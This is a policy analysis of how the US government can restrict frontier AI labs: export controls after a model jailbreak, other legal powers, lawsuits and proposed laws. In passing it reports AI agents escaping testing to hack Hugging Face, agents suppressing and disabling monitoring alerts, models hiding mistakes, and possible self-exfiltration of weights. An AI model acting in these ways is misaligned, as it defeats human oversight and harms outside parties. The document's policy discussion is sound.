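The export control would not apply if an American customer got past the model's safeguards and used it to break into a hospital's computers, because no foreign person would have received anything. The customer could also send the model's answers to a friend abroad, and the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, points out that nothing in the June order prevented this. If an answer contained controlled technology, the customer might be breaking export law, but the lab would have no way of knowing.

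During training, a model could learn to hide its mistakes or could delete files on the lab's own computers. Nothing would have gone abroad, so BIS would have no export to license. BIS could stop a Canadian engineer at the lab from reading the training code, but she might have been the person who noticed the fault. The agency would have more influence if the lab trained its model in London, because the code would have to cross a border.

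Export controls still let a lab's American employees use a model for any purpose the lab chooses, including designing its successor. The June order let Anthropic's American staff keep using both models. A lab that wants a model mainly to speed up its own research could therefore lose every foreign customer and still get much of what it wanted.

Agents that escape a test environment can attack another company by sending commands over the internet while their weights stay on the lab's servers. Commands like these are rarely controlled technology, so export law would have covered little of OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face. Export law would matter more if an agent copied its own weights to a server abroad. BIS could then try to fine the lab even if nobody there intended the transfer, but the copy would already be abroad.

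Theft of the weights is an export if the thief sends them out of the United States or gives them to a foreign person in the country. An American employee who stole the weights and ran them at home would not have exported anything. Even when the theft is an export, a spy would not apply for a license, so the control mainly gives prosecutors another charge to bring. BIS could also require better security as a condition of letting the lab keep copies overseas.

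### Weights that anyone can download

Models with published weights are mostly beyond the reach of export controls. One of them is the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, which matched Fable 5 in Anthropic's tests. The day after the June letter, the Chinese lab Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a license that lets any company run it on its own hardware, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*

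BIS could end the exemption for weights that American labs publish in the future. But copies people have already downloaded would keep working, and Chinese labs would have no reason to take down the weights they have published. A control on an American lab therefore denies a foreign attacker only the capabilities that the restricted model has and the best free model lacks.

Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, gives the government's best answer, which is that nobody can take back a capability once it has spread. If officials wait for proof that a model is uniquely dangerous, they may act too late. This is a strong argument for controlling weights before a lab publishes them. It is weaker for API access, which the lab can switch off at any time, although it can't recover what a customer has already learned or built.

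### Why an order about foreigners stopped everyone

To open an account with an AI company, people give an email address and fill in a form that doesn't ask for their nationality. The company can guess a user's location from an internet address, but a virtual private network can disguise it. Location is also a poor guide to nationality, since a Canadian in San Francisco looks like any other local customer.

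The R Street Institute concludes that complying selectively with the order was "completely impossible". That was true on the evening of 12 June, but a lab could do it with a few months' notice. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes an identity check the company already uses in a few situations. The user photographs a passport, driver's license or national identity card and may have to take a selfie. This usually takes less than five minutes.

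The law firm HSF Kramer linked new wording about nationality in Anthropic's privacy policy to the June order. That link is doubtful if the firm meant the 8 June update described in Gizmodo's *Anthropic's New ID Checks for Claude Won't Save Fable 5*, because Anthropic made that update four days before the letter. The company had announced the identity checks in April, and one of its engineers said the update had nothing to do with Fable or Mythos.

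The existing check would also not be enough to enforce an export control. Gizmodo notes that driver's licenses in most states don't show citizenship and that foreigners on visas can get them. Passports show citizenship, but many Americans don't have one. The lab would have to accept immigration documents too, because a green card holder with a foreign passport would look like a foreign person but isn't one under the EAR.

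Business customers make this harder, because the lab would need to know the nationalities of those customers' employees. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed controls for this. Lutnick avoided the problem in his letter of 26 June by exempting the foreign employees of the organizations on his list.

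In June, officials wanted to get a jailbroken model offline. Better nationality checks would make export controls less useful for this, because the model would stay available to Americans, including any who had learned the jailbreak. The lab would still lose foreign revenue, so it would still have a reason to negotiate.

### Paying customers

Anthropic's customers had Fable 5 for three days and then went 18 days without it. In its statement on the night of the shutdown, Anthropic said the model was "deployed to hundreds of millions of people." That figure probably counts everyone who had access to the model, since few products get that many users in three days.

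The damage was smaller than the figure suggests, because Anthropic's other models stayed online and most customers could keep using Opus 4.8. The company's finances also seem to have recovered. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) found that the ban barely changed its central forecast of a stock market debut in late 2026 at about $1.1 trillion. The ban raised the odds of a much worse outcome, but most of that effect disappeared when Lutnick lifted the controls. Anthropic priced its shares on 18 November, about four weeks before the forecast's median date.

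The company's value doesn't measure what its customers lost. A business that had built a product around Fable 5 could have lost far more than its subscription fee, and no one appears to have added up those losses.

### Security defenders

Alex Stamos and other security experts sent their open letter to Lutnick and Cairncross on Sunday 14 June. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reports that more than 40 people had signed by that evening, including Paul Vixie, a computer scientist, and Joe Levy, who runs the security company Sophos. SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* later put the number above 100, and by Tuesday it was close to 150.

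The signers argued that the controls hurt defenders more than attackers, but also that GPT-5.5, Kimi and Anthropic's older models could do the same kind of code review. If they were right about the other models, defenders could have switched for 18 days without losing much. The loss was probably greater for the organizations that Anthropic had given access to Mythos 5. Anthropic's Glasswing program had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in important software before the shutdown, and its first partners waited two weeks to get the new model back.

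The repair to Fable 5 may have hurt defenders more than the shutdown did. CyberScoop expected the new classifier to make defensive work with the model even harder. Axios reported that Katie Moussouris warned in June that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders. Anthropic says it will keep refining the classifier to reduce false alarms, so this harm may shrink.

Stamos also worried about other labs, telling Axios that the government had "set a precedent that American models can't do defensive security research." A lab that wants to avoid a letter might remove abilities that security teams already depend on, and those teams may not have long to make up for the loss. In late August, Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies thought organizations had only months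 to prepare for AI-enabled attacks.

The government could cite the same warning in its own defense. If attacks are coming that soon, officials have good reason to keep the best hacking tools away from attackers, even if some defenders lose them for a while.

### Foreign employees

The order barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using models they had helped build. Graylin and Rosenwasser write that up to 70% of the technical staff at leading labs are foreign-born, and conclude that a ban on foreign nationals would exclude most of the labs' engineers.

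That conclusion does not follow from the figure. Many foreign-born people are US citizens, green card holders or protected refugees, none of whom are foreign persons under the EAR. If 70% of a lab's engineers were foreign-born and half of those fell into one of these groups, the order would bar 35% of the lab's engineers. The half is hypothetical, and Anthropic's actual share does not appear to be public. The article also cites a finding by MacroPolo, a research group, that more than two-thirds of top AI researchers in the United States trained abroad, but that count does not measure citizenship.

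Even a small share could matter if it included key staff. Froman notes that some of the employees who created and maintain the Mythos-class models are foreign nationals. The government could reply that foreign intelligence services try to recruit employees, so a control that did not cover employees would leave an obvious gap. It could also point out that Anthropic's foreign employees regained access to Mythos 5 after two weeks.

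### Allies and foreign customers

SK Telecom, the South Korean carrier with suspected ties to China, lost access before the June letter. According to Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*, it earned about $1.9 million in China in 2024 and had seven employees there. Officials were concerned about its parent, SK Group, whose other companies have large interests in Chinese semiconductors and energy. Those interests are a more serious reason than the carrier's own business in China, but this also means a foreign customer could lose access because of what its sister companies do.

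Froman compares American control of AI models with China's control of magnets and Iran's of the Strait of Hormuz. He writes that other countries can either build on American models they might lose at any time, or use domestic and open models, mostly Chinese, that are a step behind. Some may accept worse models to be independent of Washington.

Competitors tried to take advantage. The Japanese lab Sakana promoted its Fugu Ultra model as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls," and the American defense contractor Palantir urged customers to consider open-weight models so that they could "control their fate." Graylin and Rosenwasser also treat the releases of GLM-5.2 and of a model from Rio de Janeiro's city government as responses to the order. Z.ai may have timed its announcement as a response, but it couldn't have built GLM-5.2 that quickly.

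There is less evidence that customers moved. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Chinese open-weight models grew from under 2% of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. Their article appeared less than three weeks after the order, so the order can explain very little of that growth. OpenRouter users can also switch models more easily than a bank or ministry with a long contract.

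A country that wanted to replace American AI with its own model would probably still need hardware that BIS controls. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* reports that American companies accounted for 96% of AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, mostly through Nvidia's chips. But it also warns that foreign suppliers can fill the gap when the United States restricts a technology alone, and it finds that Cold War export controls delayed adversaries' access to technology but did not prevent it permanently. Allies may reasonably decide to use American models now and pay for a backup, which would cost American labs some future business even if nobody leaves today.

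### The case for the controls

The government issued its order about a day after Amazon's warning. It did not have to wait for Congress. S&P Global reported that the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary license applications, don't have to approve letters like this one either. If the jailbreak had unlocked everything Mythos 5 could do, this speed would have been very valuable, because the model was already open to the public.

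Acting quickly also meant nobody outside the administration tested its evidence first. At Kessler's July hearing, Representative Pramila Jayapal asked whether the order was a reaction to a call from Amazon's chief executive. Kessler denied it and said the government makes "its own independent assessments of the risks of frontier models." He did not produce the assessment. Hoefer points out that Commerce's testing center could do such assessments, but that no published standard links its findings to particular restrictions.

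In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers had used its Claude Code tool against about 30 companies and government bodies, and said with high confidence that the Chinese state backed the hackers. It estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, with human operators stepping in only a few times in each cycle. In *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, Michael Aaron Cody cites the case as evidence against export controls, because the hackers posed as a legitimate security company and their prompts looked like defensive work.

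That is a good objection to relying on safeguards that judge each prompt, but a weaker one to controlling who gets an account, since a nationality check might have slowed the hackers down. Still, people who can pass as a security company can probably use an American's identity. BIS has other ways to act against foreign organizations, including its export blacklist. As of July, it had not added anyone to that list since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008, according to Center for Strategic and International Studies figures cited by S&P Global.

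The dispute over the export controls also ended in 18 days, whereas the two sides were still fighting over the Pentagon's supply chain label in November. The company was losing customers every day the controls stayed in place, which gave it a strong reason to settle whether or not the government was right. Still, a public rulemaking or a lawsuit would almost certainly have taken longer.

### Was Anthropic singled out?

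Lutnick restricted Fable 5 but not OpenAI's GPT-5.5, though Anthropic found in tests that GPT-5.5 could do everything in Amazon's report. The R Street Institute accused the administration of using export controls selectively against "a disfavored firm," and the Cato Institute made a similar complaint. The suspicion was reasonable, since Anthropic was already suing the Pentagon.

There was also a technical reason to treat the models differently. Britain's AI Security Institute tested an earlier Mythos model and GPT-5.5 on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GPT-5.5 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and the Mythos model succeeded more often. Cody cites the test to show that the two had broadly the same ability. The Mythos model's higher success rate also suggests that a serious hole in Fable 5's safeguards could have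 exposed more capability than a similar hole in GPT-5.5's.

Hoefer describes two ways to decide which models to control. The government could restrict a model only if it adds to what adversaries can already get elsewhere, or it could restrict any model with a sensitive ability. Under the second rule, GPT-5.5 should have received a letter too, since OpenAI rates its cyber capability as "high." Under the first, Amazon's finding did not justify a letter to anyone, because other models gave the same answers. Officials could defend restricting only Anthropic if they were worried about what a worse jailbreak of Fable 5 might release, but Lutnick did not make that argument in his letter.

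The order also left out Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's other models, several of which could reproduce Amazon's results. Officials who only wanted to hurt the company could have restricted those as well. A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" had damaged the government's trust, as Lawrence reported. How a company handles a flaw is relevant to how dangerous its model is, but "trust" is vague enough that officials could also cite it to hide a grudge.

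The government soon took an interest in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 too, and Axios reported that the company called the government's reviews unsustainable. In July, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, complained that Washington was regulating AI without transparent rules (Stan, 2026, *Brad Smith*). By mid-July, the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from both labs, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026).

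Graylin and Rosenwasser describe the limits on GPT-5.6 as an extension of the restrictions on Anthropic, but there is no public sign that OpenAI received a license requirement. Officials asked OpenAI to hold back a model before its launch, whereas they ordered Anthropic to restrict models already in use and threatened criminal penalties. The difference comes partly from timing and partly from OpenAI agreeing to the request. Nobody can tell from these two cases whether Lutnick would have sent the same letter to a lab on good terms with the Pentagon that had released a similar model and refused to withdraw it.

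## What other powers does the US government have over AI labs?

In September 2026 Trump said existing law already gives the government adequate tools to regulate and prosecute technology companies, according to a Reuters report carried in Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). A month later, Michael similarly described export controls as one of the executive branch's many tools. Most of the other tools work too slowly to take a dangerous model offline, or were designed for something else. Emergency economic powers come closest to the speed of the June letter, but they have a limit that export controls don't.

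| Power | When officials can use it | What it can do to a lab | Speed | How a lab can contest it | Use on a frontier lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | An export threatens national security or foreign policy | Require a license to serve foreigners | Hours | Constitutional claims, or a clear breach of the statute | Anthropic, June 2026 |
| Justice Department | Someone broke a federal law | Fines, damages, court orders, prison for individuals | Usually years | Trial and appeals | Google, over competition |
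| Defense Production Act | National defense requires it | Make it fill orders or hand over information | Days to weeks | Limited grounds for refusal; lawsuit | Reports under Biden; threat to Anthropic |
| Emergency economic powers | The president declares an emergency over a foreign threat | Block dealings with foreigners | Days | Lawsuit; exemption for informational materials | None known |
| Federal Trade Commission | Unfair or deceptive business practices | Demand information, order changes | Months to years | Hearing and appeals | Investigation of OpenAI |
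| Federal purchasing | An agency prefers another supplier | End contracts | Days to months | Contract and constitutional claims | Anthropic, 2026 |
| State lawsuits | A company broke state law | Penalties, court orders | Months to years | Trial and appeals | OpenAI, November 2026 |

### Crimes and civil claims

The Justice Department can prosecute a company and its staff, or sue on the government's behalf. It needs evidence that someone broke a law, and it isn't illegal for a lab to turn down a voluntary request.

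The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal statute against hacking, is the obvious law to apply to a break-in like the one at Hugging Face. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports for the Associated Press that OpenAI's system used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to get into Hugging Face's servers. A person who did that deliberately would be committing a crime. But the statute requires intentional access, and prosecutors normally prove a company's intent through its employees, none of whom appear to have wanted the attack. The case would be stronger if an engineer had watched the agents break in and let them continue.

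Lying about an incident would be easier to prosecute. Anyone who knowingly gives a federal agency false information about something important can face up to five years in prison, even if no law required them to say anything. A lab therefore may not lie to the officials who run Michael's reporting system, even if it stays out of the system itself. If a lab misrepresents its security to get paid under a government contract, the Justice Department can also sue under the False Claims Act for three times the government's loss.

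Antitrust cases take a long time. The Justice Department sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020, and the judge did not order a remedy until September 2025. His order limits Google's contracts for distributing its Gemini app, so the department has already won restrictions on a frontier lab's AI product, though to protect competition. No federal prosecution of a frontier lab over a model's behavior appears to be public.

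An investigation is expensive and embarrassing even if it never leads to charges, so the threat of one could give officials leverage. The Constitution would still limit their power to punish a company for its opinions.

### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act, passed in 1950 during the Korean War, lets the president require a company to accept a contract he considers necessary for national defense and to fill it before other customers' orders. Willful refusal can bring a fine of up to $10,000 and a year in prison. Most of the act expires unless Congress renews it.

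The Defense Production Act is better suited to getting a model from a lab than to stopping a lab. In February Hegseth threatened to use it to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions. A supplier can refuse an order under the act if it doesn't supply the item, or if the buyer won't meet its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that it had never sold an unrestricted Claude, and the government could have replied that it wanted the same model on different terms. No court had to decide, because Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk instead.

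The Defense Production Act can also work as an export control. In April 2020, the Federal Emergency Management Agency used it to block exports of certain masks and gloves without approval. The power covers services as well as goods, so officials might try to use it to restrict foreign customers' API access. But it is meant to direct scarce resources to national defense, and cutting off a foreign customer would do that only if the military needed the computing power.

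Officials have already used the act to get information from AI labs. President Biden's 2023 order on AI relied on it to make developers of the largest models report on their training and safety tests. Trump rescinded that order on his first day back in office, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, but the power to demand information comes from the act, so officials still have it. If a lab refused to hand over records of failed safety tests, the act would be a more natural way to get them than a license requirement for the lab's foreign users. The lab could probably also get a fuller court review under the act, which, unlike ECRA, does not exempt officials from the Administrative Procedure Act's provisions on judicial review.

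### Emergency economic powers

Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the president can declare an emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes largely from abroad, and then block or regulate many dealings with foreigners. The Harvard Law Review essay on the June order notes that IEEPA is broader than export law in some respects. It covers dealings in property that a foreigner has an interest in, and the Treasury's sanctions on Russia already restrict some cloud-based services. The government might therefore be able to restrict API access without showing that this access is an export.

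Trump could build on a first-term order that declared an emergency over foreign adversaries exploiting weaknesses in American information technology. The essay considers that order a poor fit because it was designed for imports and because under it agencies determine which countries or persons are foreign adversaries, which would make it hard to justify cutting off Canadians. The Treasury also has no direct equivalent of BIS's is-informed letter.

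IEEPA's exemption for informational materials is another obstacle. In 2020 two federal judges blocked the Commerce Department's restrictions on TikTok, partly because IEEPA doesn't let the government stop people from exchanging such materials, which the judges thought included the app's videos. A lab could make the same argument about a model's answers. The government would have a good reply, because a model writes each answer on request, and Treasury's sanctions rules generally don't exempt material that doesn't exist yet when the parties make their deal.

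### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. A lab might be liable for deception if it falsely told customers that it isolated its dangerous tests. To prove unfairness, the FTC would have to show that the lab's conduct caused or was likely to cause substantial harm to consumers, that they could not reasonably avoid the harm, and that the benefits of the conduct did not outweigh it.

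The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first violation. It can get an order that lasts 20 years, and then seek up to $53,088 for each breach. In 2021 it made the photo app Everalbum delete algorithms built with improperly obtained data, so an order can cover the model itself. But that case was about how the company got the data, and the FTC's authority would be less certain if it objected to a model for being too capable.

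In 2023 the FTC began investigating OpenAI over its data security and false statements that ChatGPT made about people. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, to explain how they protect children who use chatbots as companions. Neither inquiry appears to have led to restrictions on a model. In its 2025 AI plan, the Trump administration told the FTC to review investigations begun under Biden in case they unduly burdened innovation.

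### Federal purchasing

As a buyer, the government can switch suppliers without evidence of wrongdoing. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) reports that a national security memorandum of 6 June 2026 allows it to drop technology suppliers whose behavior keeps conflicting with administration policy. Klare sees the memorandum as an attempt to prevent more disputes like the Pentagon's with Anthropic. If an agency ends a contract early, the company can usually claim money but has little chance of getting the work back.

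Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* describes the Pentagon as the dominant buyer of military technology, but the Pentagon is a much less important customer for a frontier lab. Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million, about 0.15% of the $131 billion the company reportedly had on hand this fall. Losing federal contracts can still hurt a lab's reputation and its sales to military contractors, but a lab could refuse the government's terms and keep all its foreign customers.

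### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. He had sent the company an investigative subpoena on 30 September. The complaint describes an attack by about 700 AI agents that lasted roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, reports that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security practices.

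Bonta relies on two general laws. California's Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and he argues that OpenAI deceived the public with its promises about safety. He also calls the company's conduct a public nuisance, a legal term for interference with rights a community shares. He wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, return money it obtained improperly and give up any profits from the alleged violations.

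He is also seeking $2,500 per violation of the Unfair Competition Law from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If the court counted one violation per defendant for each of 80 incidents, the penalties would total $400,000. If it instead counted one per defendant for each of a million misled users, they would total $5 billion. Courts have some discretion over how to count violations, so the total is hard to predict.

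According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The gap doesn't prove deception by itself, though it looks bad. Bonta's case would be stronger if OpenAI had implied that the 27 were a complete list or had left out the serious ones. OpenAI says that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major lab has identified, and that it has published detailed technical and independent reports since the break-in.

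Those reports did not protect OpenAI. Boone writes that Bonta cited the company's October disclosure that agents used inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Federal officials are preparing to limit the liability of companies that report incidents voluntarily, but a policy for federal agencies doesn't bind a state attorney general, so a lab that reports an incident to Michael may still have to defend itself against Bonta.

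The nuisance claim could take years. California won a similar case against companies that had promoted lead paint for homes, but the $305 million settlement came in 2019, 19 years after the case began. Bonta also has to show a danger that the court can still reduce, and OpenAI will point to the stronger safeguards it has added. If he wins, an order about how OpenAI tests its models would matter well beyond California, because the company does much of its work in the state.

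Other states are using general laws. At least eight had already sued OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT harms children and gives dangerous advice. Some states also have laws written for frontier labs, including California's SB 53, which requires the labs to publish safety procedures and report serious incidents. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a group to challenge state AI laws, but the group would have more trouble challenging a general ban on deceptive business practices.

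### Amodei's proposal

On 10 June 2026, the day after Anthropic released Fable 5 and two days before the Commerce Department's letter, Dario Amodei called for a law that would let the government block dangerous models. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares frontier models to airplanes, which must pass safety tests before they carry passengers. A qualified third party would test each model for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse a release if the tests showed an unacceptable risk.

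The same day, Anthropic (2026) published a detailed version, its *Advanced AI Framework*. Its rules would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ computational operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would have to report critical safety incidents within 15 days.

Anthropic offers several options for how the blocking power could work. In one version, an agency could act if a developer had not completed the required reports, if the evaluator was unqualified or had too little time or access, or if an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could seek fines or stop the developer from releasing more models until it fixed the problem. In extreme cases, it could restrict models already in use.

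Amodei wanted protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions," and the framework suggests several ways to provide it:

- The agency would have to ask a court to impose a penalty or a block. In an emergency it could act provisionally, but the measure would lapse if a court did not uphold it within a set period.
- It could act only on the listed violations, not on its own opinion of the risk.
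- It would have to hold equally capable models to the same standards, and a developer could get a fast court review.

Under these rules, officials would have had trouble shutting down Fable 5 over Amazon's report. Amazon is an investor in Anthropic, so it would not have counted as an independent evaluator, and its researchers had not assessed the overall risk of catastrophe. Commerce's own testers thought the safeguards were strong. If the NSA had secret evidence of a greater danger, officials could not have acted on it until an evaluator confirmed it. Anthropic suggests that a government agency could eventually do the evaluations itself. That would help with secret evidence, but it would also give officials back some of the discretion the framework is meant to limit.

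### Bills in Congress

In September, senators including the majority leader, John Thune, the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill with some of the same features. According to Ya Libnan, they were debating whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers take reasonable steps to prevent harm, and send government auditors to test their products. The government could seek to block an unsafe model through a process involving federal courts, where the company could challenge the decision. The senators had not settled how much power the government would have. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft would also override state AI laws.

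Whether federal law should override state law divides people who otherwise want regulation. Anthropic opposes overriding state law unless the federal law is at least as strong as Anthropic's framework. Consumer and AI safety groups asked the Senate to let states go further than Congress, in a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). They also wanted mandatory independent audits and binding standards set by the government rather than the companies.

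The AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in the House in July, is narrower. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down or limit a model in certain emergencies, including a loss of control. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) puts the maximum fine for ignoring an order at $20 million a day. Ignoring one for 18 days, the length of the June controls, would cost up to $360 million. A lab with more than $100 billion in cash could afford that, but executives who defy a BIS letter can go to prison.

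Senator Bernie Sanders's bill goes much further and would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). Any bill that Congress does not pass before its current term ends in early January 2027 will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### The case against a new law

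Michael suspects that companies ask for regulation to hold back their competitors. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Amodei's proposal would bring new accusations of this kind. The thresholds in the framework partly answer this charge, because they would exempt a small start-up but not Anthropic. The fines would also grow with a company's worldwide revenue.

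But Anthropic already publishes many of the documents it wants to require, so the rules would cost it less than they would cost a rival starting from nothing. Large labs would also have the most staff and experience to offer officials writing the testing standards. After spending its first billion dollars on research, a new company could have to meet standards shaped by the firms it wanted to overtake. Congress could reduce this risk by paying for independent evaluators and keeping the labs from choosing their own, both of which the framework suggests.

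The administration's main objection to licensing is that delays could cause the United States to lose its lead over China. Amodei concedes in his essay that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions about complicated tradeoffs. An agency that misunderstood a test could hold back a safe model for months, including from security workers who need it.

This objection is weaker now that the government influences releases informally. If the NSA can get labs to withdraw models without a statute, companies face some of the delay Trump wants to avoid, with no published rules to follow. The administration could reply that informal requests are easier to end than a licensing agency, which would probably outlast the emergency that led Congress to create it.

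### A statute or a letter

Lutnick's June letter gave Anthropic no standard to meet. Under a statute like the one Amodei wants, a lab could check its model against published criteria before release, and would know what to fix if the government objected. It could also appeal. If officials restricted Fable 5 for something GPT-5.5 could do too, Anthropic could ask a judge to make them apply the same rule to OpenAI. Rozenshtein, who called the June order a "standardless export letter," argues that Congress has to provide meaningful standards and a defined process if the government wants to switch models on and off.

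The government would lose some speed, because gathering evidence for a judge would usually take longer than the day or so that officials needed in June. The loss would be small if the law let officials issue provisional orders first and defend them afterward. Such orders could also be milder than a shutdown. Rasser (2026) calls for milder options in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*.

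Officials would lose more flexibility than speed. A law limited to four risks might not cover an unforeseen danger until officials or Congress updated it. Officials would also find it harder to bargain with labs. Lutnick lifted the June controls after Anthropic made promises about future models, but under a statute with fixed criteria, a lab that had corrected its violation could demand its model back without promising anything more.

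A new statute would not necessarily end the use of export control letters. Anthropic's framework deals at length with how a federal law should affect state laws, but it does not propose taking away BIS's existing powers. Unless Congress made the new process the only way to restrict a model for safety reasons, officials who found it too slow could still send a lab a letter.
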